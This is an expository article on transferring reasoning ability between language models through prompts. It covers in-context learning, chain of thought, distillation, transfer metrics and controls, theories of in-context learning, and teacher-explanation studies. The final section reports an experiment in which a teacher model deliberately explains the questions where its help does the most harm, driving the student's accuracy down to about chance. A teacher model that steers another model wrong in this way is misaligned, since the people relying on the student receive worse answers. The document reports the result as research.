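# Transferring problem-solving ability between language models through the prompt

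## How one model can teach another without retraining

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Some models solve mathematics, programming or science problems far better than others, but the better ones tend to cost more to run, so developers look for ways to pass some of a strong model's ability to a weaker, cheaper one. The established method is to retrain the weaker model. A simpler method leaves that model unchanged and adds text from the stronger model to its prompt, the text it is given to continue. The added text may be solved problems, records of finished work or written advice. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Researchers want to know when such text helps the student get more answers right,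 when it leads to fewer right answers, and whether the student could have written equally good text for itself.

### Weights, prompt and context window

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns a passage into probabilities. Training adjusts billions of them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and after that they normally stay fixed. The prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies on one occasion. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), by Xiao and Zhu, writes the prompt as **x** and the output as **y**, which the model generates according to the conditional probability Pr(**y** | **x**). Changing **x** can therefore change **y** while the weights stay the same. The model keeps nothing from the prompt afterwards, so anyone who wants the same effect later has to send the same text again.

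The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, limits how much a teacher can supply. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly ten to a hundred short examples. Later models take much longer prompts.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its prompt alone, with no change to its weights. It became widely known through GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compares three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration (a solved example), and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit. For example, a zero-shot prompt might ask the model to correct "She don't like going to the park", while a one-shot prompt would first show another faulty sentence with its correction.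 On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was the best at the time for answering such questions from memory, ahead of models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

Few-shot GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference. Brown and colleagues also noticed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, which is a problem for teaching through the prompt because the student is usually the smaller model. They left open whether demonstrations add an ability or only select one the model had already learned in training.

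Demonstrations of this sort showed a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the steps between the two, which they call a chain of thought. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The plain demonstration gives 11 as the answer, while the fuller one first writes that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 after the plain demonstration and worked its way to the correct answer, 9, after the fuller one. Eight demonstrations with written steps more than doubled the score of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. (Google's largest PaLM model had 540 billion weights.) Small models did not improve, and the chains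 of thought they wrote were fluent but illogical.

People wrote those eight demonstrations. Transfer between models begins when a teacher writes them instead. Call the question x, the chain of thought z and the answer y, and let the prompt hold n worked triples:

$$D = \{(x_1, z_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, z_n, y_n)\}$$

The student then meets a new question x and produces its own reasoning and answer with probability

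$$p(z, y \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

where p depends on the student's fixed weights. The factoring comes from Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in it, so the teacher's whole influence runs through the text of D. And D enters twice. It conditions the reasoning that the student writes, and it conditions the step from that reasoning to the answer, which means that a misleading demonstration can do damage at either point.

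### How this differs from distillation

Distillation by fine-tuning uses the same teacher outputs to change the student's weights. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and a training program adjusts the weights until the student tends to produce those answers from the questions alone. What the student learned stays in its weights, whereas the prompt-only method keeps the teacher's material in the prompt, or in a file that a program copies into the prompt.

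*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by where the teacher's knowledge persists: in the weights, in reusable files, or in the harness, the program that runs a model's tools and checks its work. The survey counts a set of demonstrations as distillation if the student's program saves them and loads them every time, even though no weights change, but it excludes in-context learning whose effect ends with the current task.

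Fine-tuning happens before the student answers any questions, and Brown and colleagues report that it usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. A prompt may need only a handful, but the student has to process them again with every question. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that instructions and written-out reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the task itself. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) tested instruction files written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which increased the average input from 287 tokens to 1,293.

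Prompt caching reduces the cost of resending demonstrations with every question. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store part of a prompt for five minutes and 0.1 times to read it back. If a hundred questions arrive fast enough to share one stored set of demonstrations, the set costs 1.25 + 99 × 0.1, or about 11 times its normal price, instead of 100 times. Snell and colleagues address the cost with context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to answer without the prompt as it did with it, moving the prompt's effect into the weights.

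Access often determines the choice of method before cost does. Teaching through the prompt requires only text from the teacher and permission to send text to the student. Fine-tuning requires the student's weights, or a company willing to adjust them for a customer. Some forms of distillation also match the teacher's probabilities token by token, which requires the teacher's owner to expose them. OpenAI is closing one of the easier routes to fine-tuning. Since May 7, 2026, it has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. Active customers have until January 6, 2027 to start their last jobs, according to a company notice that a customer copied into the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

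### What a teacher can supply

In the formula above, D consists of worked triples, but it can be other text too. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that instructions, explanations and even lists of unsolved problems should be grouped with demonstrations, because all are earlier text that improves the model's later predictions. When judging transfer, though, what the teacher's text is about matters a great deal.

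A teacher model can explain the same problem that the student is trying to solve. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested this by having a teacher explain a test question to a student, which then had only to give the answer. The explanations supplied background facts or steps but withheld the answer. For GSM8K, where the complete reasoning ends in the answer, the teacher passed on only the first step as a hint. If the explanation included the answer, the student's score would mostly measure its ability to copy. The teacher must also run on every question it helps with, which reduces the saving from using a weaker model.

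Worked solutions to other problems avoid both difficulties, at least in principle, and the teacher has no more work to do once it has written them. Saha and colleagues also tested this approach. They put the teacher's explanations of selected problems in the student's prompt and did not let the teacher intervene on the remaining test questions, so any gain on those questions had to carry over from the explained problems.

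General strategies are a step further removed from the test question, because they give advice for a whole class of problems, with or without examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction files, called skills, for agents, which are models that act in several steps with tools. It allows a file to contain expertise for a kind of task but never the solution to one instance, and automated checks reject files that leak task-specific filenames, telltale numbers or expected outputs. This rule should apply more widely, because advice distilled from the solution to a test problem, or a worked solution to a near copy of it, is also help with that specific problem.

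### Measuring transfer

Let a stand for accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. The plainest measure is the gain, the student's accuracy with the material minus its accuracy without it:

$$\text{gain} = a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}$$

Dividing by the distance between teacher and student gives the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{a_{\text{teacher}} - a_{\text{without}}}$$

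Suppose a student model answers 40% of a test correctly on its own, its teacher answers 80%, and the student reaches 60% with the teacher's material in its prompt. The gain is 20 percentage points, and the share of the gap closed is 20/40, or 50%. If the student had dropped to 35% instead, the gain would have been −5 points. This is negative transfer, where the material makes the student worse.

Solutions from a stronger model can make another model less accurate, and this negative transfer is common enough to check for. Wang and colleagues gave several reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer) solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written for closely related problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one solution and by as much as 35% with three.

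The share of the gap closed is unreliable when the gap is small. If the invented teacher scored 42% and the student 40%, one extra correct answer in a hundred would close half the gap. Luo and colleagues therefore advise reporting both models' raw scores and using the ratio only when the teacher's lead is large enough to keep it stable. Some studies have no teacher score. Li and colleagues, whose instruction files come from people, divide the gain by the distance to a perfect score and call the result normalized gain. The 20-point gain in the invented example closes 50% of the gap but is a normalized gain of 20/60, or 33%, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses. The SkillsBench files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a normalized gain of 25.5%.

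These are all net figures. In Huang's study, one version of the files turned failure into success in 20 task-model pairs and success into failure in 19, so the average barely changed, much as if the files had had no effect.

### Three controls

The simplest way to measure a gain is to compare the student's results on the same questions with and without the material, but faulty scoring can distort even this comparison. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that common scoring programs for GSM8K take the last number in a model's output as its answer, while zero-shot prompts often ask for the answer in a box. As a result, the programs marked correct zero-shot answers wrong. Demonstrations taught the models to end in the expected form, which looked like better reasoning. After Cheng and colleagues fixed the scoring, the zero-shot prompt beat all the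 others in that comparison.

To test whether a gain depends on the teacher, researchers can have the student write its own demonstrations or advice, then solve the questions with that material in its prompt. If the student does as well with its own material as with the teacher's, the teacher's greater ability added nothing, even if both prompts beat an empty one by a wide margin. Saha and colleagues made this comparison by having the unaided student write its own explanation, so that the two prompts differed only in whose explanation they contained. In SkillsBench, three agents that wrote their own instruction files scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below their results with no files, while files by human experts added 18.2 to 24.8 points. The author clearly mattered there, but because the experts were people, the result leaves open whether a stronger model's files would have helped as much.

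The remaining control keeps the material the same length but corrupts its content, because a longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with rows of dots, performance fell to about the level of plain demonstrations, so in their case the words mattered. Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result with Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 models. They took demonstrations by two stronger models and masked half the tokens, shuffled the words, or replaced every word with a filler. In most settings accuracy hardly fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Qwen2.5 models were learning from the solutions.

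Huang's control file was a guide to office supplies, matched to the length of each data-science file within 1%. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with no file, 67.5% with the data-science file and 66.9% with the office guide. The 0.6-point difference between the two files is well within the noise. Huang tested no expert-written file, so it is unclear whether good material would have raised the pass rate on these tasks. *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a large library of such files, reports a comparison that did include good material. Files picked by keyword never beat irrelevant ones of the same length, but the one file a task needed made a decisive difference where the model lacked the knowledge in it.

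Filler text on the same activity as the task can itself help the model. The placebo in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) was general advice on the same activity, with every graded rule left out. In the news-writing trials, Nvidia's Nemotron model produced the graded usage of "over" in 15 of 43 news briefs with the placebo, against 1 without it. A placebo like this tests only whether the specific rules add anything to general advice. A text that cannot help has to come from an unrelated activity, as the office-supply guide did.

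## What a model takes from worked examples

A worked example shows what the questions look like, which answers are possible, how to lay out a reply and, if it is correct, how to get from a question to its answer. Only the last of these could pass on a stronger model's ability. Researchers have therefore corrupted or removed parts of worked examples one at a time to see which ones a model uses.

### Demonstrations with random answers

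In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models sixteen demonstrations, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. They tested six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, with two methods each, and counted these as twelve models. The direct method picks the most likely answer given the question, and the channel method picks the answer that makes the question most likely. All 26 datasets, which covered tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and science questions, required choosing from a small set of options. For example, one demonstration labels a sentence about rising circulation revenue "positive", and the version with random answers labels it "neutral".

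Demonstrations with random answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. With two options, a random answer is right half the time, so the researchers also tried demonstrations in which every answer was wrong. In three of four comparisons, these still produced 92 to 100% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, fell by nearly 10%.

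Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example questions with sentences from a news corpus, most set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real answer options with random English words ("unanimity" or "wave" instead of "positive") lowered the direct method's score by 5 to 16 points, but the channel method, which does not generate the answer, lost almost nothing. Showing only the questions or only the answers was about as bad as showing no examples, or worse. So the examples helped by showing the kind of text, the set of possible answers and the question-and-answer format.

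The likely reason is that the models had already learned from ordinary text that a glowing review goes with the word "positive", and used the demonstrations to identify the task. Lampinen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in which lists of problems without solutions improved results substantially. For common work such as school mathematics, seeing the problems may be enough to cue the skill, and a model strictly needs the answers only when the task is truly new.

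There are exceptions to these averages. On one set of financial news sentences, random answers lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, and Kim and colleagues (2022) found that systematically reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores. These tasks also contain no written reasoning. In a similar study of chains of thought, cited by Min and colleagues, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found that pairing a question with the reasoning from a different example seriously hurt performance, while wrong equations hurt it less than one would expect. Whether the reasoning belongs to the question seems to matter more than whether it is correct.

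### Recognising a task and learning one

Random answers cannot show whether a model is able to learn from the pairing of questions and answers, only that it often does not need to. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task it faces and applies what it learned in training. It could do this from the questions and the answers as two separate lists:

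$$p(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here x is the new question, y is its answer, and the x_i and y_i are the questions and answers in the demonstrations. The equation holds when the pairing of those questions and answers doesn't matter, but in task learning it matters because the model learns a mapping it has not seen before.

When the answers in the examples are random, a model can use the examples only to recognize the task. To isolate learning, the researchers removed every instruction that named the task and replaced the answer options with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt. "Positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, so a model could learn what each label meant only from the example pairs.

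They ran both versions on 16 classification datasets with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. Recognition was present even in the smallest models. With eight examples, a GPT-3 model of 350 million weights scored about 10 points above guessing, and an OPT model of that size 5 points. Recognition hardly improved in larger models or with more examples. Learning the arbitrary symbols improved with both, although small models scored roughly the same however many examples they saw. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the test did as well with the symbols as with the real labels. The gains were smaller on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

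Small students are therefore at a disadvantage, as the GPT-3 results had already suggested. But size is only a rough measure of ability, because training matters too. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. They also combined two small models to draw on both abilities, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice the weights.

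The symbol test also sets a fairly low bar for learning, because a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to find out that praise is now labeled 1. Pan and colleagues concede that large models might be matching patterns in the prompt to concepts from training, which would make their "learning" an advanced kind of recognition.

### Worked solutions and newer models

Solving a mathematics problem is very different from choosing a label. Cheng and colleagues, who corrected the scoring error in GSM8K, tested full worked solutions on newer models. The models in their main set had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights and included the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The problems were the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and 5,000 competition questions from a harder set called MATH. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, included an instruction to reason step by step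 and put the final answer in a box.

One experiment deliberately used the old, faulty scoring to find out what the demonstrations contributed. The researchers blanked out the question in each demonstration, then the reasoning, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage but returned to the zero-shot level only when the closing phrase was removed. The scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, so a phrase that made the model finish with its answer raised the score even when the question and reasoning were blank.

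With the scoring corrected, most of the seven tested ways of choosing eight demonstrations, from random picks to methods that favour complex or varied solutions, did no better than the zero-shot prompt. Changing the number of demonstrations occasionally helped, by around 0.2 points, but on MATH nearly every version did worse than no demonstrations. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally beat the ordinary ones and in a few settings beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH.

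Demonstrations clearly improved three weaker models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and the older Llama 2 and first Qwen with 7 billion each. They did not improve Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, which is much smaller than the older pair but more capable for its size. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the weaker models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones acquired in training, and that the examples supply them. That is plausible, but they ran the word-scrambling tests only on Qwen2.5 models with at least 7 billion weights, so it is still unclear whether the weaker models improved because of the reasoning in the examples.

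The researchers go further and say that the stronger models tend to ignore the examples. Part of their evidence is a map of attention, the mechanism a transformer (the standard design for language models) uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, little of the weight fell on the demonstrations. Another of their results suggests otherwise. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of those errors were the same. The demonstrations turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones. The model always picked its most likely next token, so the errors would have been identical if the demonstrations had had no influence. They did affect this model's reasoning, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

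*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) suggests why better models might gain less from worked examples. In its simplified model, one predictor uses the weights, another uses the context, and a gate sets how much each contributes. When training has supplied enough data for a reliable answer, the gate relies more on the weights, and further training of that kind increases this reliance. Experiments with real language models partly supported this account, since making the models memorise more in their weights could overwrite in-context learning.

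### Choosing among known procedures

There are two main theories of what happens inside a model when it reads demonstrations, and they disagree about whether a prompt can teach something new. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from how models train. To predict the next word of a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. They call such a hidden pattern a concept, θ. When the model later reads a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, it infers the concept the examples share and applies it to Marie Curie. With a finite list of concepts, the prediction is

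$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid x, D, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x, D)$$

where D is the set of demonstrations. Each concept makes its own prediction, and the model weights the predictions by how probable each concept is given the prompt. With n demonstrations, the odds of a wrong concept θ against the right one, θ\*, are its odds before the prompt multiplied by

$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(D, x \mid \theta)}{p(D, x \mid \theta^*)}$$

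If the demonstrations fit θ worse than θ\*, then r is negative and the odds shrink exponentially as n grows, so in the limit only the right concept is left. The proof requires each example to provide more evidence about the concept than is lost at the joins between unrelated examples, and longer examples provide more. Choosing among many candidates also takes relatively little context. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a later analysis puts an upper limit on the error that grows with log(N)/τ, where N is the number of candidates and τ is the length of the context. Going from a thousand candidates to a million would only double that limit at the same context length.

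The theory assumes that θ\* was among the concepts in training. To test what happens when it was not, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five concepts. When the prompt used one of the five, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, though reordering the same four examples could change it by 10 to 40%. When the prompt used a concept outside the five, in-context learning failed. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also assume training on a mixture of hidden tasks, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

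### A step of training inside the prompt

The rival account comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the ordinary way of training a model: measure the errors on some examples and nudge the weights in the direction that reduces them. For a simple model that predicts y as Wx and learns from n examples, one step replaces W with

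$$W + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

where η sets the size of the step. The researchers proved that a single attention layer, slightly simplified, can give the same prediction for a new question as a model that had taken this step. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The adjustment exists only in the numbers the layer computes while it reads the prompt, and several layers in a row can carry out several steps.

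They then trained such layers on a stream of new regression problems, each with its own rule and ten examples. The trained layer's predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly, and its weights matched the construction in the proof. This is strong evidence that small transformers trained only on regression implement gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expect gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in general.

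### A student that cannot triple

A small example shows where the two accounts differ. Suppose the teacher's procedure is to triple a number. The prompt contains the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by the new input 3, so the right answer is 9.

On the Bayesian account, suppose the student knows two procedures, adding two and doubling, and considers them equally probable at the start. Each procedure gives its own answer with probability 0.9 and any particular other answer with probability 0.01. Adding two fits the first demonstration, since 1 + 2 = 3, and neither procedure fits the second, so the demonstrations have probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 under adding two and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 under doubling. Although the demonstrations are all correct, the student gives adding two, a wrong procedure, a weight of about 99% and answers 5. Further demonstrations that fit neither procedure, such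 as 4 → 12, would not change this weight, because they reduce both probabilities by the same factor.

If the student also knows tripling but gives it a starting probability of only one in a thousand, that probability rises to 15% after two demonstrations and 94% after three. A student that already knows the procedure therefore needs only a few examples to identify it.

On the gradient-descent account, the student needs no stored rule for tripling because it can learn the rule from the two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. If it predicts y = wx, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.2, the first layer raises w by (0.2/2) × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which gives an answer of 4.5 for x = 3. Each further layer halves the remaining error, so the answer goes to 6.75, then 7.875, and approaches 9.

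The student could learn only some procedures this way. If the teacher's procedure is squaring, with 1 → 1 and 2 → 4 as examples, the best value of w is 1.8, and the student answers 5.4 for 3 instead of 9. It would succeed only if its earlier layers already computed x². The theory for larger models is roughly the same. Von Oswald and colleagues show transformers fitting a simple rule on top of features that other layers supply. For a student that lacks the teacher's procedure, the Bayesian account predicts no gain and possibly a loss, whereas the gradient-descent account predicts a gain as long as the student already computes the needed features and the demonstrations show how to combine them.

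It is hard to check this on real models, because nobody can be sure which procedures were missing from their training text.

### Using a map the model already has

One way around the problem is to invent small worlds that no training text could describe. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) place 16 fruit names at random on a hidden four-by-four grid and show the model a list of 48 to 80 fruits that traces a random walk between neighbours. Six solved pairs then demonstrate a move of two places in one direction. In one prompt, lime leads to fig and lemon to cherry, and the model has to say where pear leads. Lepori and colleagues (2026) had found that models build an internal map of such a grid but fail to use it.

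Matsutani and colleagues put solved examples from other worlds before the question, each with its own random walk, solved pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places in each world, so the examples contained no facts about the grid in the question. Accuracy still rose with the number of examples in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the examples came from grids of a different shape. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra got more than 80% right on some grids, although the prompt did not let it write out any reasoning.

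Next the researchers looked for the map inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell which fruits were neighbours. Its score is the chance that it ranks a true pair of neighbours above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Midway through Qwen3-4B the probe scored 0.78 with no examples and 0.76 with sixteen, so the examples had not improved the map. They did change where the map was stored in those internal numbers, and the model relied on it more. Erasing the map did more harm, relative to erasing random directions of the same size, when the prompt held sixteen examples than when it held none. This was true in all fifteen combinations of model and grid, and statistically significant in twelve.

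A model can also gain from the examples by simple elimination. The six pairs and the question use up 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that learns not to repeat a fruit has only three left to choose from. When the researchers scrambled the walk in the question, which destroys the map but still allows elimination, the Qwen3 models lost little accuracy, so much of their gain must have come from elimination. The three commercial models lost clearly more. But when a model picked one of the three remaining fruits, the examples made it right more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

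Correct answers mattered here, unlike in the experiments by Min and colleagues. Performance was much worse with random answers than with correct ones, and also when the examples lacked the walks or the solved pairs. A model has no earlier association to use between fruits that have only just been placed on a grid, so it has to learn the link between walk and answer from the examples.

The result falls between the two theories. The worlds were new, but the models could map them unaided, and the examples mainly taught them to use the map. This improved accuracy, but it does not show that examples can supply a procedure the model could not otherwise carry out. The answers in the examples came from the known grids rather than from a stronger model, so the study does not test whether a stronger model's solutions would have worked as well.

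The same approach helped on more practical tasks, including ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each have their own rule. Because the models solved so few puzzles, the researchers counted correct squares in the output grid instead. Copying the input grid gets 51% of the squares right on the first version of the test and 57% on the second, so higher scores are weak evidence that a model had found the rule. Their web test, which is closer to what agents do, has 177 tasks in which the model must choose the next click or entry on websites that appear in none of the examples. Models with solved examples from other sites did better than models with none.

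## A stronger model's help with the problem at hand

A worked example helps a student model only if the student can apply something from it to a new question. A teacher model can avoid that difficulty by explaining the question the student has to answer. Saha and colleagues made the first direct study of this in 2023, with models that are weak by today's standards. In their main pairs, Flan-T5-XL taught the smaller Flan-T5-Large (780 million weights), and the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA taught the 7-billion version.

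Most of the experiments used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The others used GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which gives five options per question. The student read four to eight examples solved by people, then answered either from its own explanation or from the teacher's. A budget set the share of test questions that the teacher could explain, from none to all in steps of 20%.

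When a teacher model explained every StrategyQA question, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.4%, closing half the gap to its teacher's 77.6%. Flan-T5-Large rose from 58.5% to 63.0%. On GSM8K, LLaMA-7B rose from 9.6% to 12.3% when its teacher, LLaMA-13B, gave it only the first step. Explanations written by people helped much more, raising LLaMA-7B to 81.2% on StrategyQA, above the 65-billion-parameter model's own score.

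With the roles reversed, LLaMA-65B's score fell from 77.6% to 69.1% when it answered from LLaMA-7B's explanations. LLaMA-7B scored almost exactly the same with LLaMA-65B's explanations. Compared with LLaMA-7B working alone, using LLaMA-65B either to write the explanations or to answer from them added about 8 points. The explanations therefore did not determine the answers by themselves, since the score also depended on which model read them.

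### Choosing which questions to explain

A teacher with a small budget should spend it where an explanation will change a wrong answer into a right one. Saha and colleagues score each question by its expected utility:

$$\hat{U} = \hat{c}_{\text{post}} - \hat{c}_{\text{pre}}$$

Here ĉ_pre is the teacher's estimate of the probability that the student answers correctly after the student's own explanation, and ĉ_post is the same estimate after the teacher's explanation. To make these estimates, the teacher reads a few records of the student's earlier answers with and without help, then imitates the student on the new question under each condition.

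Suppose the teacher estimates that the student has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly alone and an 80% chance with an explanation. The utility of explaining is the difference, 0.5. The utility is zero for a question the student would get right 90% of the time either way, and −0.4 for one where the explanation would lower the chance from 80% to 40%. A teacher that can explain only one of the three questions picks the first.

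The calculation requires the correct answer. In one version the teacher had the correct answers, and in the other it treated its own answers as correct. The table gives LLaMA-7B's percentage accuracy on StrategyQA with LLaMA-65B as the teacher.

| How the teacher chose | 0% explained | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.1 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
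| Expected utility, teacher's own answers | 61.1 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| Expected utility, correct answers | 61.1 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Correct answers and personalised explanations | 61.1 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 69.6 |

At a 20% budget, the rule added about 5 points, compared with 1 point for random choice. Accuracy drops in the last column because the teacher ends up explaining the questions where its explanations do harm.

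The rows that use correct answers overstate what a working system could do, since a teacher that already had the answers could give them to the student. With the weaker Flan-T5 pair, the student reached 71.3% at a 40% budget when the teacher had the correct answers, which is higher than the teacher's own 68.1%. Without them it reached 62.4%, barely ahead of the 61.1% for random choice. LLaMA-65B was right more often, so its own answers were a better substitute for the correct ones.

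The budget also covers only the explanations that the student receives. The teacher has to explain every question and then imitate the student twice on each before ranking them, so a small budget saves hardly any computation.

*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures the teacher's help in tokens. The teacher, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, starts to answer the question and stops after a set number of tokens. The student reads this opening as a hint and writes its own full answer. A small trained program predicts whether the student needs a hint and how long it should be. On GSM8K, about 80% of questions needed no hint.

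In the better of the two versions, the 3-billion-weight student first answers two or three times, and the system considers a hint only if those answers disagree. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.0% to 89.1%, at about a third of the cost of using the teacher for every problem. The teacher alone scored 98.0%. A rival method that fetches the teacher's complete answer when the student's attempts disagree scored higher than the hints, at 94.3%, but cost about half as much as the teacher.

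Longer hints helped students of every size. With 90% of the teacher's solution, a student with 1 billion weights improved from 42.8% to 76.0%, and one with 8 billion improved from 84.8% to 95.2%. The smallest model gained the most points but closed only 60% of its gap to the teacher, compared with 79% for the 8-billion-weight model. Most of a solution to a short word problem often includes the final calculation, so the longest hints probably revealed many answers. A hint of 10% added only 1.4 points for the smallest student and 3 for the largest.

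### Explanations fitted to the student

Saha and colleagues also tried to tailor each explanation to the student, which later methods do more thoroughly. They collected questions that the student had answered incorrectly with its own explanation but correctly with a human one. They showed the teacher a few of these questions with both explanations in its prompt, and the teacher then wrote new explanations in the style that had worked.

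The personalised explanations were shorter and more direct. One question asks whether Narcan, a drug for opioid overdoses, would have prevented Amy Winehouse's death. The ordinary explanation describes her as a British singer who died of alcohol poisoning in 2011 and adds that Narcan is a brand name for naloxone. Given this explanation, the student wrongly answered yes. The personalised explanation has two short sentences: Narcan reverses opioid overdoses, and Winehouse died of alcohol poisoning. Given this one, the student answered no.

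Personalising added 2.4 points for LLaMA-7B at a 20% budget and less at higher budgets. The gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Some of the new explanations read like arguments for a known answer. For example, one question was whether Planned Parenthood can tell a student's university about a herpes infection. The personalised explanation was that the organisation has no access to the person's medical records. This led the student model to the correct answer, no, but the claim is strange because Planned Parenthood treats patients.

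### Later questions with no explanation

The gains described so far are on questions that the teacher explained. In the experiment on StrategyQA questions it had not explained, the teacher added two explained examples to LLaMA-7B's prompt in each of five rounds. The student's accuracy rose from 55.7% after the first round to 61.6% after the fifth. The student finished at 57.9% with the same kind of examples but no explanations, and at 53.9% with explanations it had written itself.

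Saha and colleagues report this as a 6-point improvement, from about 55% to 61.6%. Part of that comes from having more examples, since the student also improved with plain question-and-answer pairs. The explanations added 3.6 points at the end and only 1 point after the third round, while results varied by 1 to 5 points between runs. In the main experiments, the same student had scored 61.1% with a handful of examples written by people and no teacher. The teacher's ten examples therefore did about as well as the human examples, which is a much weaker result than the one for explained questions.

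### Misleading teachers

A teacher that can estimate where an explanation helps can also estimate where it hurts. Saha and colleagues reversed the ranking, so that Flan-T5-XL explained the questions with the lowest expected utility first. Flan-T5-Large's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 53.0% at a 20% budget and to 50.8% at 60%, about what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. Choosing questions at random gave 61.0% at the 60% budget.

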